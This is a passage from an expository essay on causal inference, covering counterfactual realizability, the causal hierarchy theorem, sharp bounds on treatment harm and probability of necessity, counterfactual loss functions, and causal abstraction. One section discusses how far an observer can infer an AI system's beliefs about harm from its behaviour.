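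An ordinary randomised trial makes the comparison fair by preventing hidden factors from influencing the action, but it discards what the inclination reveals about those factors. Recording the inclination before randomising keeps that information. Among gamblers inclined to play machine 1, a coin flip then decides who plays which machine, so the two groups contain the same mix of drunk and sober people. The experiment is in effect a separate randomised trial for each inclination. A hospital could run such an experiment by having doctors write down their intended prescription before drawing lots.

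In simulations of the casino, Bareinboim and colleagues compared a standard bandit algorithm with a version that recorded the inclination. The standard algorithm's total reward fell further behind the best policy's at a steady rate, while the modified algorithm learned to act against the inclination.

The experiment assumes that the experimenter can identify a person's final intention, even though people can change their minds while deliberating. Skalnes illustrates two further conditions with a driver whose steering wheel contains a computer that can override him. The computer must sense his choice accurately, and the road must not change before the computer acts.

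The counterfactual is harder to estimate for a series of decisions. If the computer overrides the turn signal, it can still detect which way the driver then tries to steer, but not which way he would have steered if it had left the signal alone. Skalnes leaves open how to estimate the counterfactual in such cases.

### Which counterfactuals can an experiment reach?

Researchers long assumed that experiments couldn't sample counterfactuals directly. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, say that when the evidence and the action contradict each other, no experimental setup can reproduce both. Recording inclinations avoids this problem in one case, and Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, ask how far the idea extends.

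A distribution is realizable if some sequence of physical actions on a single unit can produce a sample from it. This differs from being identifiable, which means we can calculate the distribution from other data and assumptions. The main constraint on realizability is that a unit can go through each causal mechanism only once. Giving a patient the other drug a month later doesn't get around this, because she may have changed, for instance by developing a tolerance, so the later occasion counts as a new unit.

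The casino experiment respects this constraint, because the gambler forms one inclination and one machine pays him or doesn't. Sampling a patient's outcomes under both treatments would violate it, because her body would have to respond twice. Raghavan and Bareinboim give an algorithm that determines whether a distribution is realizable, given a diagram of the causes and a list of what the experimenter can do, and they prove that it identifies every realizable distribution.

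One of the less obvious realizable cases involves an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage. Auditors want to know whether it penalises certain car colours. Colour could also affect the tickets indirectly, by changing how other people drive around the car and so how fast it goes. The auditors isolate the direct effect by recolouring the car in the video. The other drivers respond to the real colour and the software responds to the edited one, so each mechanism still runs only once. The auditors can then measure how often the software would have ticketed the same driving in a car of another colour.

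The new data can also help estimate counterfactual quantities that no experiment can measure directly. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, give a complete algorithm for finding which of these quantities are determined by the realizable ones. They also derive bounds for some of the quantities that remain undetermined, and show in simulations that counterfactual data can narrow those bounds.

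In the example of the doctor with the backwards inclination, survival rates alone show only that the share of patients who would die on treatment 1 but live on treatment 2 is between 0 and 0.20. The hospital can find the exact share if it records her inclinations before assigning treatments by lot. She prefers treatment 2 for 20% of patients, all of whom would die on it, so none of them belong to this share. The other 80% would all live on treatment 2, and a fifth of them would die on treatment 1, so the share is exactly 0.16. If her inclinations were less informative, the hospital would get a narrower range instead of a single number.

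*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) presents a method for choosing which evidence to gather. It labels one joint probability of this kind an assumption rather than an experiment. Setting that probability to zero means assuming that the exposure harms nobody, which a researcher would have to justify on other grounds. Park and Lee likewise restrict their agents to counterfactual actions that the experimenter can physically carry out.

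The casino's gamblers face the same limit. Suppose they knew the whole payout table and always opposed their inclinations, winning 45% of the time. Their hindsight regret would still depend on how often the other machine would have paid when theirs didn't. If their machine, which has the better odds, pays whenever the other would have, the regret is 0. If the two machines never pay on the same occasion, it is 0.15. Each gambler plays only one machine at a time, so they can't tell from their winnings which is true, however many rounds they play.

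## Why does agreement about interventions not settle counterfactuals?

A gambler at the casino can't learn his hindsight regret from his winnings, and a hospital can't learn from survival rates how often a treatment kills people who would have lived without it. Both need to compare two actions in the same case, but their data show the result of only one action at a time. With only two actions and two outcomes, simple arithmetic gives the range of answers consistent with the data.

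### One free number

Suppose a treatment raises survival from 0.5 to 0.8. Each patient belongs to one of four types, depending on whether she would live or die with the treatment and without it. Let h be the share who would live untreated but die treated. The survival rates then determine the other three shares in terms of h:

| | Lives if treated | Dies if treated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives if untreated | 0.5 − h | h | 0.5 |
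| Dies if untreated | 0.3 + h | 0.2 − h | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

No share can be negative, so h can't be below 0 or above 0.2. Every value in that range is possible, because for each one we can build a model with a single background factor that has four values, one for each type of patient, and a function that looks up the outcome for that type. All of these models predict survival rates of 0.5 and 0.8, so no trial, however large, can provide evidence for one over another.

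Let h be the probability that a patient would die if treated but live if untreated. In the model of Richens and colleagues, h is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.10 for treatment 2, but in the coarse model with a single severity score, it is 0 for both. If no treatment is the default, h is the expected harm. If a patient died after treatment, the probability that she would have lived untreated is h/0.2, where 0.2 is the death rate with either treatment. A court that had only the survival rates couldn't rule out any value of this probability from 0 to 1.

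The survival rates leave only one possible value of h when we can neither raise nor lower h without changing them. To raise h by a small amount ε, we have to take ε from the patients who live either way and ε from those who die either way, then add ε to each of the other two types. This is impossible only if nobody lives either way or nobody dies either way. To lower h, we do the reverse, which is impossible only if one of the other two types is empty.

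h is fixed only if both changes are impossible, which requires an empty cell on each diagonal. One cell from each diagonal always makes up a whole row or column, so that row or column totals zero and one of the survival rates is 0 or 1. Conversely, if a row or column is empty, the totals determine the remaining cells. For instance, if every untreated patient dies, the treatment can't kill anyone who would have lived without it, so h must be 0.

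With more options, the data leave more undetermined. Three options give eight types of patient. Their shares must add up to 1 and match three survival rates, which leaves four free numbers. Ten options leave 1,013 free numbers. With three options, even knowing the joint distribution of every pair of outcomes leaves one free number, which is why populations A and B in the previous section could differ.

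### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem. It depends on a precise definition of when one rung of Pearl's ladder collapses into a lower one.

Two structural causal models agree on a rung if they give the same value to every probability on that rung. Each probability on the middle rung concerns outcomes under at most one intervention, while a probability on the top rung can combine outcomes under several. For a given model, the top rung collapses to the middle one if every model that agrees with it about interventions also agrees with it about counterfactuals. The comparison covers all models with the same modelled variables, whatever their functions and background factors.

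If agreement about interventions did settle counterfactuals, a researcher could run the experiments, build any model that matched the results, and get the right counterfactuals from it, even if the model's mechanisms were wrong.

According to the theorem, collapse almost never happens in models without causal loops that have finitely many modelled variables, each with finitely many values. Models that agree on the whole top rung count as one, so each class of models corresponds to a point whose coordinates are probabilities. The points where any rung collapses to a lower one form a set of Lebesgue measure zero, which has no volume. If we drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over these points, the probability of a collapse would therefore be zero.

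In the treatment example, we can plot the two survival rates as a point in a square whose sides run from 0 to 1. The rates determine h only if the point lies on one of the square's four edges. Because the edges have no area, almost all pairs of rates leave h undetermined.

The general proof also resembles the argument about ε. Bareinboim and colleagues find two settings of the background factors that give some potential outcome different values, then swap those values with a small probability. This swap, if done carefully, changes some joint probability without changing any interventional probability.

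Observations never determine the effects of all interventions, because for any model there is another that fits the same observations but disagrees about some intervention. In special cases, though, the effects of interventions can determine all counterfactuals. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X. Any model that predicts the interventions correctly must also make Y copy X in every unit, which determines all its counterfactuals.

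"Almost never" is relative to a smooth distribution over models, which gives no weight to deterministic ones, but people build deterministic systems all the time, including much of their software. The theorem also doesn't quantify how much two models' counterfactual answers will differ. If only one untreated patient in 1,000 survives, interventions still don't settle every counterfactual, but h is at most 0.001, so the expected harm is known almost exactly.

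Models that agree about every intervention can also disagree widely about counterfactuals. Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard's *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* gives an example that we can read as a drug trial. Half of the patients recover only if they take the drug, and the other half recover only if they don't. In every experiment, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. The results would be the same if the drug did nothing and half of the patients were going to recover anyway, even though in the first case the drug determines whether each patient recovers.

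### Could an experiment reveal a collapse?

Ibeling and Icard prove that a researcher can't show by experiment that she is dealing with one of the exceptions. They use topology, which concerns which models are close to each other, instead of volume, which depends on how one measures the space of models.

Ibeling and Icard treat a hypothesis as a set of possible interventional probabilities. Experiments can verify it if there is a series of tests, using more and more data, whose probability of accepting the hypothesis never exceeds a fixed limit if it is false and approaches 1 if it is true. They prove that experiments can verify a hypothesis exactly when its set is open, which means that a true hypothesis stays true after any small enough change in the probabilities. This holds even if a researcher can sample from every conceivable experiment at every step.

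"More than 40% of untreated patients survive" is an open hypothesis, but "No untreated patient ever survives" is not, because even if a million untreated patients all died in a trial, the survival rate could still be one in a billion.

In the topological version of the theorem, the cases where interventions determine all counterfactuals form a meager set. A set is nowhere dense if every region contains a smaller region with no points of the set in it, and a meager set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. A meager set contains no nonempty open set, so no experiment can verify that a case belongs to it.

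So experiments can't verify any assumption that would let researchers infer arbitrary counterfactuals from experimental and observational data. One such assumption is that a treatment never kills anyone who would have lived untreated, which sets h to 0. A trial could refute this assumption if it showed that the treatment lowers survival. But if survival rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the result is equally consistent with an h of 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

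Ibeling and Icard's version also covers models with infinitely many variables, such as models of time series, if no single complete course of events has positive probability. It applies to individual quantities as well as to the top rung as a whole. For example, even when researchers know the order in which the variables arise, the probability that a patient would live if treated and die if untreated is undetermined except in a meager set of cases.

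### What the theorem leaves open

Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem shows that models with the same interventional predictions will usually give different answers to at least one counterfactual question, if nothing else restricts them. But they warn against reading this as a general impossibility result. Some counterfactual questions may still have a definite answer. For example, the casino's inspectors could answer one by combining two kinds of data. Further assumptions can settle more of these questions.

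Strong enough assumptions can even determine the answer to every counterfactual question. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, study two classes of models where suitable assumptions do this. One class relies on monotonic functions. In the other, the bijective models, a variable's background factor can be calculated exactly from the variable's value and the values of its causes, as in Pearl's linear example of dose and outcome.

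In our example, whether a patient survives can't reveal their background factor exactly. If it did, the factor could have only two values, and under each treatment one value would mean life and the other death. The survival rate would then have to be either s or 1 − s for some fixed number s, which can't give both 0.5 and 0.8.

The theorem also assumes that researchers see only the distribution of results, not several responses from the same unit. With a computer program, they can often see several. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, studied neural networks that classify images of handwritten digits. They could edit the same image repeatedly and observe the network's response each time, so every response concerned the same unit.

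The method tries edits on which the remaining candidate explanations disagree and discards those that predict the wrong response. It needed an average of 13.6 edits per image before the remaining explanations agreed about every edit within a set limit. A doctor can't try a series of treatments on a patient this way, returning the patient to the same starting state each time. The method's guarantee also holds only if the true explanation was among the original candidates. When a network bypassed an internal component that every candidate relied on, some of the guarantees failed without warning.

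### Which averages can a trial determine?

Without extra assumptions or repeated runs, trials can still determine the average of some quantities that involve two potential outcomes. Let g(i, j) be the value of such a quantity for a patient with outcome i untreated and j treated, where 1 is survival and 0 is death. Its average over the four types of patient is

(0.5 − h) g(1, 1) + h g(1, 0) + (0.3 + h) g(0, 1) + (0.2 − h) g(0, 0)

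If we collect the terms that contain h, we find that each unit of h changes the average by

g(1, 0) + g(0, 1) − g(1, 1) − g(0, 0)

A trial therefore determines the average only if this expression is zero. Here is the calculation for four quantities, with no treatment as the default:

| Quantity | Lives either way | Lives only if untreated | Lives only if treated | Dies either way | Change per unit of h |
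|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit minus harm | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Benefit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Better of the two outcomes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Of the four quantities, only benefit minus harm passes the test. We get hindsight regret by subtracting the actual outcome from the quantity in the last row.

The expression is zero exactly when g is a sum of two terms, one for each outcome. If it is zero, then g(1, 1) = g(1, 0) + g(0, 1) − g(0, 0), so g(i, j) always equals g(i, 0) plus g(0, j) − g(0, 0). The first term depends only on the untreated outcome and the rest only on the treated one. Conversely, if g is such a sum, its average is the sum of two averages, and a trial can measure each separately. For example, benefit minus harm is j − i.

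The same reasoning works when there are more than two possible outcomes. We apply the test to every choice of two untreated outcomes and two treated ones. If g passes every time, it is the sum of a term that depends only on the untreated outcome and a term that depends only on the treated one. If g fails for some choice, we can move a small share of patients among the four types formed by pairing those outcomes, as before, which changes the average of g but not the trial results.

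When a quantity fails the test, a decision based on it may depend on a guess about the joint law. In an example from Koch and colleagues, a judge must either release an arrestee or impose cash bail. 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released, and 6/7 would under bail. The judge scores 1 for releasing someone who would be rearrested only under bail, and 1/2 for imposing bail on someone who would be rearrested only if released.

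If the two outcomes are independent, about 12% of arrestees would be rearrested only under bail, and releasing everyone has the higher average score. But the same rearrest rates also allow that share to be zero, in which case bail scores higher. The two options tie when the share is 1/42, or about 2.4%. The recommendation to release therefore depends as much on the independence assumption as on the rearrest rates.

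### Losses with several options

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, extend the additivity condition to any finite number of options and outcomes. A loss is a score that a decision-maker wants to keep low. A counterfactual loss can depend on the decision d and on the outcomes y the person would have had under every option. Koch and Imai call it additive if we can write it as

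loss(d, y) = c(y) + w0(d, y0) + w1(d, y1) + …

with one term w for each option. Each of these terms can depend on the decision and on the outcome under its own option. The term c can combine all the outcomes in any way, but it can't depend on the decision. All the terms can also vary with recorded characteristics, such as the patient's age.

Koch and Imai prove that the difference in expected loss between every pair of policies is identifiable if and only if the loss is additive. They also prove that the expected loss of every policy is identifiable if and only if we can write the loss in additive form without c.

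Hindsight regret meets the first condition, with the best of the patient's outcomes as c, but not the second.

Expected harm-penalized utility fails even the weaker condition. In our example, treating everyone rather than nobody changes it by 0.3 − λh, where λ is the agent's harm aversion. The data don't determine this difference unless λ is zero.

Four conditions are necessary for these results:

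- The recorded outcome is the one the person would have under the option they actually received.
- Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the option they received is independent of their potential outcomes.
- Everyone had some chance of receiving each option.
- The loss can't be infinitely large or small.

A randomised trial that includes every option meets the first three conditions if participants take the option they are assigned. The casino's records violate the second condition because the gamblers chose for themselves. Koch and Imai compare policies that may use only recorded characteristics and chance, so the rule that gamblers act against their inclination qualifies only if the records include that inclination.

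Identifiability here also means that, whatever the survival rates, every joint law that could have produced the data gives the same answer. A trial may determine more in particular cases. For example, if a disease kills everyone who goes untreated, we know the expected harm exactly, even though harm isn't additive.

The results also don't allow for outside knowledge about the joint law. Suppose that survival is the only outcome, and that we can order the options so that anyone who would survive under one would also survive under every later one. With K options, there are then only K + 1 types of patient, and the K survival rates determine the share of each type. Koch and Imai prove that every counterfactual loss is additive in this case. We can order the options this way if they are only no treatment and treatment 1, in that order, but not if we add treatment 2.

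With only two options, an additive loss always ranks policies in the same way as some loss that depends only on what actually happened. Suppose a hospital fines a doctor $100 whenever she treats a patient who would have lived anyway. It would rank policies the same way if it instead paid her $100 whenever an untreated patient lived. The doctor's totals under the two schemes differ by $100 for each patient who would live untreated, whatever she does.

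With three or more options, a loss that depends on counterfactual outcomes can rank the options differently from a loss based only on what actually happened. Koch and Imai's example is a judge who can release an arrestee, supervise him or detain him. A penalty for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released is additive, because it depends on only one potential outcome. If 70% of arrestees would commit no crime when released, the expected penalty for detaining everyone is 0.7 times the penalty for each such case. No loss based only on what actually happened ranks the options the same way as this penalty in every population. A penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented isn't additive, because it depends on the same person's outcomes under both release and supervision.

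According to Koch and colleagues, someone with the preferences behind additive losses can care about what would have happened under other options, but not about which outcomes go together in the same person. The doctors who favour treatment 1 do care about which outcomes go together.

An additive loss can't capture that concern. Like the factual objectives that Richens and colleagues criticise, it ranks the treatments the same way in any two environments with the same survival rates, even if the more harmful treatment differs between them.

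## How wrong about harm can a model with perfect interventional predictions be?

Consider again a treatment that raises survival from 0.5 to 0.8. A model that predicts both rates correctly can put h, the share of patients who would live untreated but die treated, anywhere from 0 to 0.2. To see how this range depends on the rates, let p0 be the survival rate without treatment and p1 the rate with it. Everyone who counts towards h would live untreated, so h can't exceed p0. They would also all die if treated, so h can't exceed 1 − p1. And if the treatment lowers survival, it must kill at least enough people to account for the drop. Together, these limits give

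max{0, p0 − p1} ≤ h ≤ min{p0, 1 − p1}

Tian and Pearl (2013, originally 2000) show in *Probabilities of Causation* that these bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow the range without more data or assumptions.

The width of the range equals the smallest of four numbers: the survival rate and the death rate, with and without treatment. The estimate of h from a model with perfect interventional predictions can therefore be off by at most 0.5, and by that much only when both survival rates are 0.5. Both rates are 0.5 in Ibeling and Icard's imaginary drug trial, where the drug might have no effect on anyone or might determine whether each patient survives.

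### After a death

Expected harm applies to a patient who has not yet been treated. Once a treated patient has died, her family will ask whether she would have lived without the treatment. Tian and Pearl's probability of necessity measures this as the probability that an outcome would not have happened without the action, given that both happened.

If a lottery decided who got the treatment, the probability of necessity for a death is h divided by the death rate under treatment, which is why a range of 0 to 0.2 before treatment becomes 0 to 1 after a death. Other survival rates give different ranges:

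| Survival untreated | Survival treated | Expected harm, before treatment | Probability of necessity, after a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0 to 0.001 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.67 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.125 |

In the third row, only one treated patient in 1,000 dies. A doctor planning treatment hardly needs to know h, but a court judging that one death can't exclude any probability that the treatment caused it. The last row is more informative about deaths, because few patients would have lived without the treatment.

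The survival rates narrow the range of possible probabilities more for patients who survive. The treatment saves a share 0.3 + h of all patients, which is between 0.3 and 0.5 in our example. Dividing this share by the survival rate of 0.8 gives a probability between 0.375 and 0.625 that the treatment saved a given survivor.

Courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure to a hazard more than doubled the risk of the injury. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is sound but conservative. If the hazard multiplies the risk by RR, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 1/RR, so it exceeds one half whenever RR exceeds 2. In the fourth row of the table, the treatment triples the death rate, so the lower limit is 0.67.

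A treatment can cause deaths without doubling the death rate. Treatment 2 cuts the rate from 0.5 to 0.2, so a court using the doubling rule would never hold it responsible for a death. Yet in Richens and colleagues' model, half of the patients who die on it would have lived without it.

### What doctors' choices add

The ranges after a death apply to patients who were randomly assigned the treatment. If doctors chose who got it, a trial alone puts no limit on the probability of necessity, even for a treatment that lowers survival. The doctors might have given it only to patients who would have died anyway.

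Records of what happened when doctors chose freely can help. Tian and Pearl combine them with trial results to get sharp limits on the probability of necessity (PN) for a death:

- PN is at least [P(death) − P(death | do(no treatment))] / P(treated and died).
- PN is at most [P(survival | do(no treatment)) − P(untreated and survived)] / P(treated and died).

The first expression is uninformative if it is below 0, as is the second if it is above 1. The numerator of the second is the share of all patients who got the treatment and would have lived without it. We can't observe that share directly, but we can calculate it. We take the share of all patients who would live untreated, which the trial gives, and subtract the share who went untreated and lived, which is in the records.

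Suppose two hospitals use treatment 2, and a trial at each has found a survival rate of 0.5 without it and 0.8 with it. Outside the trials, doctors at the first hospital give the drug to patients who look strong enough to bear it, who happen to be exactly the robust ones. Doctors at the second give it to patients who look too weak to recover alone, who are exactly the ones who aren't robust. Each hospital treats half of its patients, and 80% of those treated survive.

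At the first hospital, every untreated patient dies. The trial implies that half of all patients would live untreated, so these must be the half who got the drug. Everyone who died on it would therefore have lived without it, and the probability of necessity is 1. At the second hospital, every untreated patient lives. They are the half who would live untreated, so everyone who died on the drug would also have died without it, and the probability of necessity is 0.

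At both hospitals, the combined data also fix h at exactly 0.10. The second hospital's doctors therefore harm nobody with the drug, even though it would unnecessarily kill 10% of patients if everyone took it. A judge asking about this patient's death and a regulator asking about the drug should get different answers.

Hidden factors that influence treatment usually make data harder to interpret, but here they supply the missing information, as the gamblers' inclinations did at the casino. If the doctors' choices had nothing to do with robustness or allergy, survival rates in the records would match those in the trial and would not narrow the range of possible answers. Real doctors' choices presumably depend only partly on these traits. A later paper with the same main title, *Probabilities of Causation* (2022), studies how much improvement to expect from adding observational data. The method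 also requires the trial and the records to cover the same population, which is often doubtful because trials tend to exclude the sickest patients.

### Assuming that a treatment makes nobody worse off

Researchers can also narrow the range with an assumption. The best known is monotonicity, which here means that h is 0. This is true for treatment 1 but not for treatment 2. Under this assumption, the probability of necessity is 0 for every death, and the probability that the treatment saved a given survivor in the trial is 0.375, the lower end of its range.

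Tian and Pearl show how to use the same combination of data to test monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment makes nobody worse off. If it holds, treating more people can never reduce the number of survivors, so overall survival when doctors choose the treatment must lie between the two trial rates, 0.5 and 0.8. It is 0.4 at the first hospital and 0.9 at the second, so monotonicity fails at both. However, a harmful drug can still pass the test. If doctors gave treatment 2 to a random half of their patients, overall survival would be 0.65, which is within the limits, but the drug would be just as harmful.

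Epidemiologists who study hazards often assume the opposite, that exposure never prevents a death. The trial data rule this out for our treatment, which saves at least 30% of patients, but the assumption may be reasonable for a toxic chemical. Suppose half of the people in a town work with such a chemical, and over some period 30% of the exposed and 14% of the unexposed die. A common calculation attributes (0.30 − 0.14)/0.30, or 53%, of the deaths among the exposed to the chemical.

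Tian and Pearl show that this calculation requires a second assumption, that the two groups would have had the same death rate without the chemical. That may be false, because workers are often healthier than other people. In the town, 22% of people died, and 15% of the townspeople were both exposed and died. If 10% of the whole town would have died without the chemical, the formula gives (0.22 − 0.10)/0.15, or 80%. The usual figure is too low because only 6% of the exposed would have died anyway.

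With more than two outcomes, monotonicity settles less. Suppose that half of untreated patients die and half end up disabled, while half of treated patients end up disabled and half recover. The treatment might move everyone up one step, or it might let the patients who would have died recover and do nothing for the others. Nobody is worse off in either case, so the harm is 0. But the probability that a patient who recovered would have died without the treatment is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) derives sharp bounds on this kind of probability for ordered outcomes. Monotonicity narrows the bounds but usually doesn't reduce them to a single value.

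A weaker assumption is that patients who would do well untreated also tend to do well with treatment. Wu and Wang report that a positive correlation of this kind is often reasonable and can tighten the bounds considerably. In our example, the correlation ρ between a patient's two outcomes determines h:

h = 0.1 − 0.2ρ

The survival rates allow any ρ from −0.5 to 0.5. Assuming that ρ is not negative halves the range for h, to between 0 and 0.10. Treatment 2 is at the upper limit of that range because robustness and allergy are independent in the model. A drug whose side effects came from a strong immune response might well kill robust patients more often than others, and the assumption would then be falsely reassuring.

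### The fraction harmed

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studies the same quantity outside medicine under the name "fraction negatively affected". In one of his examples, a company tests a new version of its website and finds that half of the users shown each version click. As in Ibeling and Icard's trial, the change may affect everybody or nobody, so he argues that an average effect of zero does not show that the change is harmless.

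His bounds reduce to those at the start of this section when we know nothing about individual users, and they tighten when the data include characteristics that predict the outcome. For example, if a change lowers the average outcome in some identifiable group, it must harm someone in that group, even if it raises the overall average.

Kallus applies this to a French experiment in which unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private one. The outcome is whether they found work within six months. Switching everyone from private to public counselling would raise employment slightly on average, so a government might do it to save money. The lower bound on the fraction harmed by the switch is zero when the analysis ignores personal characteristics, but when it includes them, both the bound and its confidence limit are above zero. Some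 people who would have found work with private counselling would therefore stay unemployed.

This shows that the switch would harm someone, but not whom. Kallus suggests looking first at the people whose predicted effect is negative and describing how they differ from the rest. He also proves that data of this kind can never show harm from the best personalised policy, which gives each identifiable group the option with the better average outcome. The lower bound on the share of people harmed by that policy is always zero, though the upper bound usually isn't.

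Kallus also gives bounds for numerical outcomes, which we can apply to the antipsychotic aripiprazole. At the best dose, patients improved by an average of 10.4 points more than patients on placebo. If improvements on the drug and on placebo each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is within the range the trials found, then anywhere from 0 to 79% of patients could do better on placebo. At 79%, those patients might do very slightly worse on the drug while the rest gain about 50 points each.

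Expected harm has a different upper extreme because it also depends on how much each patient loses. It could reach 11.3 points if the patients who would do best on placebo would do worst on the drug. Richens and colleagues' model gives about 0.005 points. Neither extreme is believable, but the measured improvements are consistent with both.

### When does the uncertainty change the choice?

An agent may not need to know h exactly to make the right choice. Suppose it maximizes harm-penalized utility, which subtracts λ times the expected harm from the survival rate. Treating a patient scores 0.8 − λh and not treating scores 0.5, so treating is better when h is below 0.3/λ.

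Since h is at most 0.2, treating is better for every possible h if λ is below 1.5. An agent with such a λ would make the same choice using the severity score, the table of eight units or any other model that fits the survival rates. At λ = 2, treating is better if h is below 0.15 and worse if h is above it, so two models that agree about every intervention can lead to opposite choices. But however large λ is, not treating can't be better for every possible h, because h might be 0.

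When two treatments have the same survival rate, any λ above zero makes the choice between them depend entirely on which does more harm. If the rates are instead 0.85 and 0.80, the treatment with the higher rate is certain to be better only when λ is below 1/3.

If the value of h matters but the agent doesn't know it, Richens and colleagues suggest in an appendix that the agent replace the expected harm with its upper bound, which is min{0.5, 0.2} = 0.2 in our example. The agent then never accepts more harm for a given benefit than its λ allows, whatever the true h.

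But the upper bound on harm is the same for both treatments, so an agent that uses it can't tell them apart. Telling them apart was the original reason for measuring harm. At λ = 2, treating scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the agent leaves patients untreated even when the only option is treatment 1, which never does the harm the agent is avoiding. In every 100 patients, it would let 30 die whom treatment 1 would have saved.

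Another rule is to minimise the largest possible loss from choosing wrongly. At λ = 2, treating scores 0.1 less than not treating if h is 0.2, and not treating scores 0.3 less than treating if h is 0. An agent following this rule would therefore treat, and would do so for any λ below 3. The two rules disagree for every λ between 1.5 and 3, and the survival data give no reason to prefer one over the other.

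The same appendix gives an upper bound on harm after a patient has died, but the printed formula inverts a ratio. It gives an upper bound of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, although the harm for a patient who dies on treatment 2 is 0.5. Correcting the ratio gives an upper bound of 1, consistent with Tian and Pearl.

### What an agent's behaviour reveals about its beliefs

So far we have asked what someone with accurate survival rates can conclude about harm. Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an outside observer can conclude about an AI system's own view of the harm it does. They assume that the system acts as if it had a structural causal model and chose whatever maximises expected utility according to that model, but they make no claim about how it works internally. The system's beliefs are the probabilities that the model implies.

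An agent is called grounded if its model gives the right probabilities for the effects of each of its decisions in the training environment. This is interventional agreement between the agent's model and the world. Assuming that an agent is grounded might be fair if it has learned by trying its actions many times and seeing the results.

Their measure of how harmful the agent believes a decision d to be, compared with a baseline d0 in context c, is the counterfactual harm gap:

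Ω(d, d0, c) = E[max{0, Yd0 − Yd} | c]

Here Y is a utility of 0 or 1. The quantity is expected harm as Richens and colleagues define it, with the expectation taken under the agent's model rather than the real world.

Bellot and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of a grounded agent puts sharp bounds on Ω but generally doesn't determine it. Their theorem contains a slip, however. For our example, the printed formula gives a range of 0.3 to 0.5, which is the range for the share of patients who would live under both actions. Their proof correctly reduces the gap to the share who would live under the baseline and die under the decision, and the bounds for that share are the ones we started with:

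max{0, E[Yd0 | c] − E[Yd | c]} ≤ Ω ≤ min{E[Yd0 | c], 1 − E[Yd | c]}

Suppose a hospital tests two AI systems that may give treatment 2 or no treatment. One has learned the table of eight units and the other the severity score. Both are grounded, and both treat every patient because treatment raises survival. According to the first system's model, the treatment kills 10% of all patients, who would otherwise have lived, while according to the second's it kills none. However long the hospital watches, it can't tell which system has which model, and it can conclude only that each system's Ω is between 0 and 0.2.

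Behaviour reveals more about a system's beliefs when its decision lowers survival. If the hospital's baseline is to treat, and a grounded system leaves a patient untreated, it must believe that this has an expected harm of 0.3 to 0.5, so it cannot believe that its decision is harmless.

An agent's views on fairness are harder to infer than its views on harm. Bellot and colleagues also define a fairness gap, which compares a person's expected utility with what the agent believes it would have been had the person belonged to a different group. The range of possible values for this gap is always 1 wide and always includes zero, while the range for harm is never wider than 0.5.

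These results depend on the agent maximising ordinary expected utility, so its beliefs about harm don't affect its choices. If it maximised harm-penalized utility instead, its choices would reveal something about those beliefs. For example, if an agent with a λ of 2 gives the treatment, it must believe that h is at most 0.15. But an observer would have to know λ to infer this, because harm enters the agent's calculation only as the product λh. An agent that thinks a treatment is harmless makes the same choice as one that thinks it is harmful but doesn't care.

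The other assumptions can also fail. If the agent's beliefs about survival might be off by 0.1 for each action, the range for Ω widens from 0–0.2 to 0–0.3. If the agent has learned to pursue something other than the utility the observer measures, and nobody knows how the two are related, the observer can't infer which actions the agent would prefer in a new environment. Because of such limits, Bellot and colleagues suggest designing AI systems' world models deliberately, or finding ways to infer them, instead of relying on behaviour alone.

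## What must a coarse model preserve?

A hospital that watches an AI system from outside can learn only a limited amount about the system's world model. The system's designers are better placed, because they may have a detailed causal model and can check a coarse model against it. Causal abstraction is the study of such comparisons. Its basic tool is a map from each state of the detailed model to a state of the coarse one, and definitions of abstraction differ in which predictions they require to agree under that map.

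### Matching the results of each intervention

In 2017, Paul Rubenstein and co-authors defined a relation between models that they called an exact transformation. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, restate it with two maps. The first, τ, turns detailed states into coarse states. The second, ω, turns each permitted intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse one. The coarse model is an exact transformation if, for every permitted intervention i and every coarse state s,

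P_coarse(s | do(ω(i))) = P_detailed(τ(state) = s | do(i))

There are two routes from a detailed intervention to a coarse result. We can carry out the intervention in the detailed model and simplify what happens, or simplify the intervention and carry it out in the coarse model. Both routes must give the same probabilities. (The definition also requires ω to reach every permitted coarse intervention, and to respect inclusion: if one intervention sets everything that another sets, the same must hold for their coarse versions.)

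In an example from Beckers and Halpern, a campaign can show 99 voters either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters form three groups of 33, and members of the same group respond with the same probabilities. The coarse model replaces the 99 votes with three group totals and the overall count with the winner. It can be an exact transformation as long as the permitted interventions concern only the advertisements. An intervention that changes voter 3's vote has no obvious counterpart among group totals, so we can't use this coarse model to determine whether her vote was decisive.

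Even when every intervention has a counterpart, an exact transformation can get harm badly wrong. Take two small models, Same and Flip, each with two actions and a fair coin U as the only background factor:

| | Outcome under action 0 | Outcome under action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same | U | U |
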